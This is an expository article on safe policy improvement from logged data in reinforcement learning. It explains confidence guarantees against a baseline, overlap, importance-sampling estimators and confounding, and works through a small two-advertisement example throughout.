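# Safe policy improvement from logged data without a model: how a new policy is trained and tested against a baseline

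## What the task is and what counts as success

Safe policy improvement means using only past records to replace a decision rule already in use with a better one, while keeping the chance of choosing a worse one below a set limit. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Such systems usually learn by trial and error, which is a poor option where a bad rule loses money or harms people for as long as it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that worked out much of the theory, uses the example of a sometimes fatal disease for which doctors already have a treatment policy and records of earlier cases. They should adopt a new policy derived from those records only if they are highly confident that it is at least as good as the current one.

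Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of records. A characteristic failure is that the policy may favour actions that the records hardly contain, so its estimates of their value are extrapolations. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that the error can also spread, because training computes each state's value from the estimated values of the states that follow. A policy can therefore look excellent on the records and do badly in use. A common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the actions in the data, but that alone does not quantify the remaining risk.

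### A case: offers on a bank's website

In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh trained policies that choose which offer a bank's website shows each visitor. They had records from two banks' campaigns. One campaign had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, and the other had twelve offers and 4,000,000 interactions. In both campaigns, the bank had shown randomly chosen offers to a small share of visitors.

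The *state* is the information the system has about the visitor at each visit, such as the time since the last visit, the location and how many times it has shown them each offer. The *action* is the offer the system shows, and the *reward* is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action a in each state s, usually written π(a|s). A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from all of one user's visits.

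The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Often the sum is discounted, which means the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1), where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. Thomas also rescales the return to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting a lower limit on the return and dividing by the difference between the upper and lower limits. The *performance* of a policy π, written ρ(π), is the expected return when the system follows π, or the average return over an unlimited number of users. It can't be observed directly and has to be estimated from data.

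The definition of the return determines which policy counts as better. Theocharous and colleagues illustrate this with two invented policies. A greedy policy pushes the final offer at once. Half of the visits bring a click, but the visitors do not return, so it earns 0.5 clicks per visit and per visitor. A patient policy collects six clicks from four visitors who keep returning, for 17 visits in total, so it earns 0.35 clicks per visit and 1.5 per visitor. The patient policy is therefore better if the trajectory is a user's whole history and the return is total clicks, but worse if each visit is its own trajectory.

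### The formal problem

Each trajectory in a log has a *behaviour policy*, the policy that was running when the system recorded it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, state the problem with these inputs:

- a dataset D of trajectories, each labelled with its behaviour policy
- a baseline ρ−, the performance below which a new policy must not fall
- a limit δ on the probability of returning a policy that does fall below it.

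The output is either a policy or the message "no solution found". If Ψ stands for the algorithm, the requirement is

Pr( Ψ returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ− ) ≤ δ.

The user chooses ρ− and δ. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and ρ− to an estimate of the current policy's performance. The requirement applies to the true performance ρ(π), whatever estimate the algorithm uses, and it must hold however the user tunes the algorithm.

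Many papers use a looser version. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) requires that, with probability above 1 − δ, the new policy perform at least as well as the behaviour policy minus an admissible loss ζ. This matters when comparing guarantees, because if performance is measured from 0 to 1, a method with ζ = 0.1 may return a policy that is 0.1 worse than the behaviour policy and still count as successful.

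### What the limit δ covers

The probability in the requirement is a probability over datasets. Thomas holds ρ−, δ and the behaviour policies fixed. The trajectories vary, because another month under the same policies would have brought different visitors and clicks. Brunskill (2019) points out in *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning that the dataset is therefore a random variable, and so is the policy that an algorithm computes from it. If 1,000 teams each ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05 on their own month of logs from the same website, on average at most 50 of them would receive a policy that performs below the baseline.

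With probability at least 1 − δ, a safe algorithm returns either "no solution found" or a policy at or above the baseline. This does not mean that a team that receives a new policy can be 95 percent sure of it when δ = 0.05. Suppose that, of 1,000 teams, 940 get "no solution found", 10 get a good policy and 50 get a bad one. The algorithm meets the requirement, yet five out of six of the policies it returned are bad. Thomas gives an extreme example in which no policy can reach the baseline and the algorithm returns "no solution found" with probability 1 − δ whatever the data. That algorithm is safe by the definition, but every policy it returns is bad. Thomas and his colleagues first published their method as high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), but he later dropped the name because it implied a guarantee of improvement that the method does not give. Later papers have mostly kept the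 old name.

### Refusals and the improvement rate

"No solution found" is a legitimate result. It means that the data do not support a change at the chosen δ, so the present policy stays in place. The candidate may still be good. An algorithm that always returns this result has an error rate of zero but is useless, so an error rate is not very informative without the rate of improvements.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates in a simpler setting with a single decision per person. The mistake rate is the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, and the improvement rate is the probability of returning one that is strictly better. The paper also reports the value gain, which is the size of the improvement. On synthetic data with δ = 0.05, it compares its method with two versions of HCPI and with a plain procedure that picks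 the policy with the highest estimated value and then tests it. The paper's method kept its mistake rate at or below 0.05 over more than 2,000 repetitions. The ranking of the methods depended on the amount of data, which the mistake rate alone would not have shown. The plain procedure did best with 500 records or fewer, and the paper's method improved most often and by the most from 1,000 records on.

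The results of Thomas and colleagues should be read the same way. One of their test problems is Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The strictest version of their method never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but produced improvements with 900. When they ran the method repeatedly, using each new policy to collect data for the next, it wrongly approved a policy on Mountain Car less than 0.6 percent of the time, well under the allowed 5 percent. They saw no errors on a small grid maze or a digital marketing task, but the performance curves for the marketing task average only ten runs, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence. An error rate far below the limit may mean that the test is stricter than δ requires, or that few of the candidate policies were bad.

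Some methods offer stronger guarantees but need far more data. Conservative policy iteration, an earlier method, guarantees with high probability that it will improve the policy, as long as the policy is far enough from the optimum. It has to collect new data from the environment, in amounts Thomas found impractical. Other algorithms aim to come within a set distance of the best possible policy. Thomas cites one that needs about 10¹⁷ time steps on a grid maze similar to his own. On his maze, his methods give a high-confidence improvement after about 1,000. Much of that difference arises because his methods only aim for a policy no worse than the baseline and are allowed to return no new policy.

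### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *safe* only if it assumes nothing except that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, the system may see only part of the state, and the rules are the same for every trajectory. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because old data is useful for future decisions only if the future resembles the past.

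A *semi-safe* algorithm would be safe if not for one added assumption that is reasonable but false. Typically, it assumes that the average of the estimates follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this is nearly true with many trajectories, but it is generally not exact for a finite number. The assumption makes the test less cautious, so it can approve a good policy using fewer trajectories, but the real error rate may exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues think semi-safe algorithms are most useful where the Markov assumption is even less accurate. For instance, visitors to a website change with the season, and even an exact statistical bound does not correct for that. This is a fair argument against using many more trajectories to remove the smaller error, though the two errors can still add up.

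"Safe" has another meaning when applied to a single policy. A policy is safe if the data at hand establish, with confidence 1 − δ, that its performance is at least ρ−. Whether it is good depends only on its true performance in its environment. More data can therefore make an unsafe policy safe without changing the policy.

### Other meanings of safety

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. Here it means protection against uncertainty about the environment's parameters. Researchers also use it for protection against chance events within a known environment, the ability to interrupt a system, and careful exploration of hazardous surroundings.

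This meaning of "safe" is most likely to be confused with the one used in work on dangerous states and hard constraints. In that work, steps can carry a cost separate from the reward, and a safe trajectory is one with no cost. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), for example, uses benchmarks in which between 9 and 52 percent of the recorded trajectories are safe. Shielding, which blocks actions that could lead into forbidden states, serves a similar purpose. The requirement on Ψ includes no such constraints. It applies only to average performance, so a treatment policy could raise the average outcome, harm some patients more than the old policy did, and still pass. Someone who needs both kinds of protection has to combine them, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

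### Working with or without a model

A *model* is an estimate of the probability of each next state and the expected reward for every state and action. A *model-based* method builds a model from the log and uses it to evaluate the new policy. The model may be wrong just where the new policy goes and the old one seldom went. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) addresses this by considering a set of plausible transition probabilities and maximising the improvement over the baseline in the worst case. The paper also proves that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so larger problems require approximations. More recently, *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the model-based approach to learned "world models", though for systems that keep collecting data while they learn.

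A *model-free* method works from the logged returns, or from learned values of actions, without estimating how the environment moves from state to state. Theocharous and colleagues chose this approach because accurate simulators of advertising systems are very hard to learn from data. Model-free methods usually use importance sampling, which reweights the logged returns to estimate the new policy's returns. Laroche and colleagues grant that such methods can give guarantees even in environments with infinitely many states, but note that the estimates vary widely from one dataset to another and that the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

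Model-free methods either test a policy after training or constrain it during training. HCPI takes the first approach, training a candidate policy on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Laroche and colleagues, takes the second, copying the current policy wherever the log has too few examples of an action. SPIBB also has a model-based form, and in finite environments the two forms produce policies of the same value.

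The two families need different information about the baseline. HCPI needs the baseline as a number, ρ−, while SPIBB needs the baseline policy itself or an estimate of it from the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) treats the case where the policy is estimated. Laroche and colleagues consider SPIBB's requirement more natural, since the aim is to improve an existing policy. That holds for a firm that wrote its own system, but it is less obvious for a hospital, where the "policy" is what the doctors do in practice.

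### The running example

In a much smaller example of an advertising system, each visitor comes twice, and at each of these two steps the system shows advertisement A or B. A visitor clicks on A with probability 0.2 and on B with probability 0.5, whatever happened before. The return is the number of clicks divided by 2, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The behaviour policy shows B with probability 0.2 at each step, so the chance of a click at each step is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26. Since the return is the average over two steps, the policy's performance is also 0.26, and this is the baseline ρ−. The candidate policy produced by training shows B with probability 0.6 at each step, so its performance is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38.

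| Advertisements shown | Expected return | Probability under the behaviour policy | Probability under the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| A, then B | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| B, then A | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| B, then B | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The candidate performs 0.12 above the baseline, but an analyst who has only the log does not know this. About 4 visitors in 100 see B twice under the behaviour policy, whereas 36 in 100 would under the candidate, so the log has the least data on a case that the candidate would make common. Returns also vary widely between visitors, with a standard deviation of 0.31 under the behaviour policy, more than twice the gap that the test has to detect. The analyst must work out how many trajectories are needed before a test may approve the candidate. If the baseline were 0.6, the right answer would always be "no solution found",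 however many trajectories there were, because even a policy that always shows B performs at only 0.5.

In practice, the analyst does not know the click probabilities and has to use sample means and variances, which change from one log to the next. Later calculations with this example use the true means and variances instead, so the results show what a typical log of a given size would support. Results from real logs would vary around these values.

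## Preparing the logs and setting the baseline

### What each record must hold

Importance sampling gives each trajectory an *importance weight*, which is the probability of its actions under the candidate policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. In the running example, the candidate shows A half as often as the behaviour policy (0.4 against 0.8) and B three times as often (0.6 against 0.2). A visitor who saw B and then A therefore has a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a visitor who saw B twice has a weight of 9. To compute the weights and returns, the analyst needs a log with:

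- every step of each trajectory in order, with its state, action and reward
- the behaviour policy that was running, including its version
- the probability that this policy gave to the action it took at each step.

The trajectories must be complete because the weight is a product over the steps. If the log is missing the first visit of the visitor who saw B and then A, the weight comes out as 0.5 instead of 1.5. The log must also include visitors who never clicked, since leaving them out raises every average. It should record the states as the system had them when it made each decision. If someone corrects a value afterwards, the analyst may evaluate the candidate on information it would not have when deployed.

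Recording the probability at the moment of decision is safest. An analyst can recompute it from the state and the policy version, but only if the old version still runs and the log holds all of its inputs. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a decision system with a built-in logger that records each decision as it happens and joins the reward to it later, which suits delayed rewards such as clicks.

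### Overlap between the policies

If the behaviour policy never takes some action in a state, the log contains no evidence of what that action leads to. *Overlap* requires the behaviour policy to give a probability above zero to every action that the candidate might take in each state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating a policy only requires data on what that policy would do, whereas finding a good policy requires data on what the best one would do. An analyst can therefore secure overlap by barring the candidate from actions that the behaviour policy never takes.

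Missing overlap causes no visible error. The formula never divides by zero, because an action with zero probability under the behaviour policy never appears in the log. Suppose the behaviour policy in the running example always shows A. Every visitor then sees A twice, which has probability 1 under the behaviour policy and 0.16 under the candidate, so every weight is 0.16. The mean return is 0.20, so the estimate of the candidate's performance averages 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032, although the true value is 0.38.

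For a safety test, an estimate that is too low is much less dangerous than one that is too high. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that missing overlap can only lower the expected value of ordinary importance sampling, which averages the weighted returns, as long as no return is negative. The proof has four steps:

1. The expected weighted return is a sum over the trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce. Each one contributes its probability under that policy, times its weight, times its return.
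2. The behaviour policy's probability cancels with the denominator of the weight. This leaves the trajectory's probability under the candidate times its return.
3. The candidate's performance is the sum of the same products over all the trajectories that the candidate can produce.
4. The first sum omits the trajectories that only the candidate can produce. Their returns are at least zero, so omitting them cannot raise the total.

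If w is the weight and R the return, the result is

E[w × R] = Σ Pr(τ|π) R(τ) over the trajectories τ possible under the behaviour policy ≤ ρ(π).

In the example, the omitted trajectories account for 0.348 of the candidate's 0.38. A lower confidence bound on the remaining 0.032 is also a lower bound on ρ(π), so the guarantee still holds, but the test will reject many good candidates.

Rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 makes them non-negative only if the lower limit holds for every possible trajectory, including those not in the log. The worst logged return may be too high a limit, because a treatment nobody has tried could produce a worse one. That return would be negative after rescaling, and the proof would no longer apply.

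The proof also does not cover weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. Thomas gives a counterexample with two outcomes, one with a return of 0 and the other with a return of 1. The candidate produces each half the time, so its performance is 0.5, but the behaviour policy always produces the outcome with a return of 1. The weighted estimate is then 1 however large the log is. Thomas also proves that the mean weight is 1 when overlap holds and at most 1 when it does not. In the example where the behaviour policy shows only A, the mean weight is 0.16, which is the share of the candidate's trajectories that the log could contain.

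### Deterministic behaviour policies

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so every action in its log has probability 1. The weight is therefore the product of the candidate's probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. This means that no weighted return can exceed the plain return, and the candidate's estimate cannot exceed the current policy's average in the same log. The lower bound is still valid, but it cannot show that the candidate is better than the policy that produced the data, however many trajectories the log contains.

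A firm that wants to use this method therefore needs to randomize some of its decisions before it has a candidate policy to test. *Δ-OPE* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which a separate logging policy adds randomness to the production policy, the one the firm would otherwise run. In one of Thomas's simulated marketing experiments, the current policy produced 90 percent of the log, and a policy that chose at random between two groups of advertisements produced the rest. The current policy got about 4.3 clicks per 1,000 visits and the random one 2.7, so the randomization reduced total clicks by roughly 4 percent while it ran.

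### Unknown action probabilities

Some logs contain the actions but not their probabilities. The analyst can estimate an action's probability in a given state by counting how often it occurs there. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using estimated probabilities instead of the true ones often reduces the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimated and true performance.

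A single step of the running example shows why. The candidate would show B with probability 0.6. Suppose that B makes up 18 percent of the displays in one log, although its true probability is 0.2. With the true probability, each display of B has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, so B's total weight is 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 per logged display, which is less than 0.6. Using 0.18 instead raises each weight to 0.6/0.18 = 3.33 and the total to exactly 0.6. The estimated probability corrects for a chance shortage of B in this log, but not for chance in the clicks.

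The correction works only if the estimate comes from the log the analyst is evaluating. Suppose the 0.18 came from a separate log of 200 visitors, where an error of 0.02 is common. The evaluation log has no matching shortage of B, so the estimate of the candidate's performance averages 0.435 instead of 0.38, and more evaluation data does not lower that average.

Hanna and colleagues found the same pattern on a small grid maze. Estimating the probabilities from the evaluation data reduced the error at every sample size, while estimating them from separate data did worse than using the true probabilities, especially in small samples. When they used neural networks on two simulated robots, with 400 trajectories at a time, the error fell for both, but the difference was not statistically significant for one of them. On one robot, the estimate began too high and ended too low as the network trained.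 The network gave ever higher probabilities to the logged actions, which shrank the weights, so the result depends partly on when training stops.

In large samples, Hanna and colleagues reduced the error further by letting the estimated probabilities depend on earlier states and actions, even though the true policy used only the current state. In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain this by splitting the error into variance and bias. A longer history reduces the variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, but increases the bias, which shrinks faster with n. Their upper limit on the bias contains the factor C^(2T), where T is the number of steps and C limits the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. With C = 3, as in the running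 example, each extra step multiplies this factor by nine. Using history is therefore most promising with many short trajectories and riskiest with a few long ones.

Lowering an estimator's mean squared error does not preserve an exact confidence guarantee. Mean squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but a safety test has to limit how often its lower bound exceeds the true performance. Exact bounds require independent terms whose expected value is no higher than ρ(π). When the probabilities are estimated from the same log, every weight depends on every trajectory, so the terms are not independent. The estimator is also biased, and its lower variance is proven only for large samples. An algorithm that relies on such estimates is therefore semi-safe, even if the bound it uses is otherwise exact.

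*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) and *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2021) both construct confidence intervals from logs of unknown behaviour policies, without using the action probabilities. These methods instead need assumptions about the functions they use to represent the value of each action. If a system is still collecting data, it is simpler to start logging the probabilities.

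### Hidden reasons behind human decisions

A more serious problem with logs of human decisions is that people may act on information that nobody recorded. For example, a doctor may choose a milder treatment after noticing that a patient looks frail. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) defines an *unobserved confounder* as an unrecorded variable that affects both the decision and its outcome.

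Suppose shop staff choose between advertisements A and B, and each visitor comes once. Half of the visitors are keen and click with probability 0.5 on either advertisement. The others click with probability 0.1. The staff can see who is keen, and they show B to 80 percent of the keen visitors and to 20 percent of the others. The log doesn't record who was keen or how the staff chose. It has equal numbers of A and B, with click rates of 0.18 and 0.42. An analyst would conclude that always showing B raises the click rate from 0.30 to 0.42, and a larger log would only make the analyst more confident of this, but the rate would actually stay at 0.30.

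Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, point out that exact evaluation is impossible in this situation. The analyst can still compute limits on the policy's value by assuming that the confounding is no stronger than a certain level. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, describe this approach, called sensitivity analysis: define a set of possible confounding situations and take the lowest value that the policy has in any of them. One widely used version limits how far the hidden information can change the odds of an action. With unlimited data from the shop, it gives these results:

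| Assumed limit on the change in the odds of showing B | Lowest possible click rate if the staff always show B |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.42 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.32 |
| Factor of 4 | 0.26 |

The staff's click rate is 0.30, so the case for showing only B fails once the assumed factor exceeds about 2.3. The actual factor is 4, because the odds are 1 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 for keen visitors. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, recommends this kind of check, in which the analyst raises the assumed strength of the confounding and sees how quickly the lower bound falls. The analyst cannot determine the right factor from the data and has to ask people who know how the staff choose.

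When a trajectory contains many decisions, assuming worst-case confounding at every step can make the bound too low to be useful. Namkoong and colleagues therefore consider cases where hidden information mainly affects one decision. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children, they used their method to reject conclusions that were not robust and to confirm others. Any such guarantee depends on the assumption about confounding as well as on δ. Hidden confounding does not arise when software makes the decisions using only information it also logs.

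### Choosing the baseline

In the formal requirement, the baseline ρ− is a fixed number. The simplest choice is a target the user sets before looking at the test data, such as a contractual click rate. The target can be higher than current performance if switching policies is expensive. In a simulated marketing experiment by Thomas and colleagues, the current policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor. With 2 million trajectories, the 95 percent lower bound for the new policy was 0.077. They thought this guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching, so they collected 3 million more trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.0803.

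More often, the baseline is the current policy's measured average return, which has its own error. The 0.0765 came from 1 million simulated trajectories. Since most visitors never click, its standard error is roughly 0.0003, about half of the 0.0005 gap to the first lower bound. In the running example, the average of 1,000 returns has a standard error of 0.01. A log can easily give 0.25 when the true value is 0.26, and a policy with a true value of 0.255 then counts as an improvement even though it is worse. One remedy is to compute an upper bound for the current policy and a lower bound for the candidate, each with an error probability of δ/2, and require the lower bound to be higher. This works but needs more data than necessary.

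If several policies produced the log, its overall average can be a poor baseline. In Thomas's log with 10 percent random choices, the average is about 4.16 clicks per 1,000 visits, so a candidate with 4.2 would beat it and still be worse than the current policy. The current policy is usually the right comparison because it stays in place if the candidate fails. If an earlier policy did better and the firm could bring it back, that policy is a stricter and more sensible baseline. But the highest of several measured averages is probably partly luck, so using it tends to make the baseline too high.

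When people made the logged decisions, the current policy may be an average that no individual follows. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, note that clinicians may differ substantially from the average behaviour in the data. A treatment policy could therefore beat the hospital's average and still do worse than its best doctors.

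### Testing the difference directly

If the current policy produced the log, the analyst can avoid a separate estimate of the baseline by computing, for each trajectory,

D = (w − 1) × R.

With overlap, the expected value of w × R is the candidate's performance, and the expected value of R is the current policy's. The mean of D is therefore the candidate's gain, which is 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 in the running example. The probability of returning a policy worse than the current one must then be at most δ.

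The variance of D is 1.007. The candidate's estimate has a variance of 1.237 and the current policy's has a variance of 0.096. If the two estimates were independent, the variance of their difference would be the sum, 1.334 after rounding. It is lower because both estimates use the same trajectories, so a visitor who clicks often raises both. Their covariance is 0.163, and subtracting it twice from the sum gives 1.007. Nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the 4 percent of visitors who saw B twice, for whom w − 1 is 8.

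With 1,000 trajectories, the approximate 95 percent lower bound on the gain is

0.12 − 1.645 × √(1.007/1,000) = 0.068.

The same normal approximation gives the following results for the other comparisons:

| Comparison | Lower bound on the gain |
|---|---|
| Candidate against a fixed target of 0.26 | 0.062 |
| Separate bounds for the two policies from one log, each with error probability 0.025 | 0.032 |
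| Independent estimates from two logs of 1,000 trajectories each | 0.060 |
| Direct test of the difference on one log | 0.068 |

The direct test even does slightly better than the fixed target, although it also accounts for uncertainty about the current policy. This happens whenever twice the covariance is greater than the variance of the current policy's returns. *Δ-OPE* also uses this advantage in training, by searching for the policy with the highest lower bound on its improvement over the production policy. The advantage is largest for small policy changes, because then most weights are close to 1 and D is close to 0.

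These bounds are approximate, so a test that uses them is semi-safe. Both *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) and *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) prefer the normal approximation in practice because strict intervals are usually too wide. An exact test is also possible, but some exact bounds do not allow negative values, and D can be negative. Because D is never below −1, the analyst can add 1 to every term before computing the bound, then subtract 1 from the result.

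Missing overlap still makes the test more cautious, since it lowers w × R and leaves R unchanged. This no longer holds if the log comes from a third policy, because the current policy's returns then need weights too, and the term becomes (w for the candidate − w for the current policy) × R. If the logging policy never takes some action that the current policy takes, the estimate for the current policy is too low and the gain can look too large. The logging policy must therefore have some chance of taking every action the current policy takes, including those the candidate would never take.

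## Estimating the new policy's value from old data

### Why the method needs no model

An importance weight is the ratio of two probabilities, each of which depends on both the policy and the environment. The environment's contribution is the same in both, so it cancels, and the analyst can compute the ratio without a model of the environment.

A trajectory τ starts in a state s₁. At each step the policy chooses an action, and the environment then produces a reward and the next state. The probability of the whole trajectory under a policy π is therefore a product:

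Pr(τ|π) = P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(r₁, s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × P(r₂, s₃|s₂, a₂) × …

The factors written with P belong to the environment. They include, for example, the probability that a visitor who saw advertisement A clicks on it and later returns. These factors do not depend on the policy, because the visitor reacts to the advertisement and not to the rule that selected it. If β is the behaviour policy, Pr(τ|β) contains exactly the same P factors, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

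w = Pr(τ|π) / Pr(τ|β) = [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂)] × …

Only the action probabilities remain, and the analyst knows those. Thomas proves that the cancellation also works when both policies choose actions based on a partial observation of the state, because the factors for the hidden part cancel too. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that the probability of the trajectory stopping also cancels.

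The ordinary importance sampling estimate is the average weighted return:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

With overlap, the estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over all possible logs is the candidate's true performance ρ(π).

### The weights in the running example

With ratios of 0.5 for A and 3 for B, the estimate is made up as follows:

| Times the visitor saw B | Share of the log | Weight | Expected return | Contribution to the estimate |
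|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| One | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.168 |
| Two | 0.04 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.180 |

The contributions add up to the candidate's true performance of 0.38, and the weights average 1. But 4 percent of the visitors supply almost half of the estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of those visitors happen to be in the log and how often they click.

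The variance of a single weighted return is 1.237. If the firm ran the candidate and recorded its returns directly, the variance would be 0.118. Importance sampling therefore needs about ten times as many trajectories for the same precision.

A common summary of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. Since the mean weight is 1, it is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. In the example, the mean squared weight is 0.64 × 0.0625 + 0.32 × 2.25 + 0.04 × 81 = 4, so 1,000 trajectories have an effective size of about 250. This figure is only a rough guide because the formula ignores the returns. It is too optimistic for ordinary importance sampling here, since the true loss is a factor of ten, not four.

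Thomas computed such an estimate for a larger problem, his grid maze, using 500,000 trajectories from a random policy to evaluate a better one. The average weighted return was 0.900, correct to three decimals. However, about 70 percent of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68, although no unweighted return can exceed 1. An estimate from a few trajectories is therefore usually too low and occasionally far too high. It can still be unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates.

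With continuous actions, such as the dose of a drug, the variance can be infinite. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* points out that this can happen even when the policies are normal distributions. If both policies draw the dose from a normal distribution with the same mean, the variance of the weight is infinite once the candidate's variance is at least twice the behaviour policy's. The candidate then chooses extreme doses much more often than the behaviour policy does. The sample variance from a finite log is still finite, so the analyst has to check for infinite variance using the policies themselves.

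Data from another policy can give a lower-variance estimate of the candidate's value than data from the candidate itself. For a single visit in the example, a policy that shows B 70 percent of the time gives a variance of 0.219, against 0.236 for the candidate, which shows B 60 percent of the time. Showing B more often helps because its clicks contribute most to the candidate's value and vary the most. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) both use this effect to design the policy that collects the data. Their methods require a firm that can still choose how to randomize, so they don't help one that has only an old log.

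### Weighting each reward separately

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the whole return by the whole weight. A click on the first visit cannot depend on which advertisement the system shows on the second, so the second ratio adds only noise to the first reward. *Per-decision importance sampling* leaves it out. If wₜ is the product of the ratios up to and including step t, the estimate from one trajectory is

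Σ γ^(t−1) × wₜ × rₜ, summed over the steps t.

Suppose a visitor sees A and clicks, then sees B and does not click, for a return of 0.5. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies this return by 1.5 and gets 0.75, while the per-decision version multiplies it by only the first ratio, 0.5, and gets 0.25. The per-decision estimate is still unbiased, and its variance in this example is 0.739, down from 1.237.

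The method requires the return to be a sum of rewards from individual steps, so it does not work for a return such as "1 if the visitor clicked at least twice". It also does not help if the only reward comes at the end, because that reward needs the full weight anyway.

Negative rewards make safety tests harder. In Thomas's maze, the per-decision estimates from the same 500,000 trajectories all lay between about 0.8 and 1.6, a much narrower range than 0 to 68. But most steps in the maze carry a negative reward, and a huge weight could in principle multiply one of those rewards. The lowest possible estimate was so low, about −10⁵⁸, that methods for computing lower confidence bounds perform poorly, because they depend on how far the lowest possible value is from the true one.

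Thomas's solution is to subtract the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting and add the total back afterwards. The estimates can then never fall below zero. But much of the improvement disappears, and in the maze the largest estimate rose again to 60. In the advertising example all rewards are zero or positive, so this step is unnecessary.

### Weighted importance sampling

In weighted (or *self-normalised*) importance sampling, the sum of the weights replaces n:

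estimate = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result is a weighted average of logged returns, so it lies between the lowest and highest return. If the log happens to contain too many visitors who saw B twice, the numerator and the denominator both rise, and much of the error cancels. In large samples, the variance in the example is 0.531 per trajectory, less than half that of the ordinary estimate. With 1,000 trajectories, the standard error is 0.023 for the weighted estimate and 0.035 for the ordinary one. On his mazes, Thomas found that the weighted estimate's mean squared error was typically several orders of magnitude lower than the ordinary estimate's.

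The estimate is biased but *consistent*, meaning it converges to the true value as the log grows. In the example, the bias with n trajectories is about −0.36/n, or −0.0004 for 1,000 trajectories, which is negligible next to the standard error.

The bias matters much more when few trajectories are relevant to the candidate. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels:

w₁R₁ / w₁ = R₁

The estimate is then the logged return, and its expected value is the behaviour policy's performance, which in the example is 0.26 instead of 0.38. As relevant trajectories accumulate, the estimate moves towards the candidate's performance, but this may take a very long time. In one of Thomas's comparisons, the behaviour policy performed at about 0.90 and the candidate at about 0.97. The candidate produced one particular trajectory half the time, but the behaviour policy produced it with a probability of about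 10⁻⁴⁷. After 4 million trajectories, the weighted estimate had hardly moved towards 0.97.

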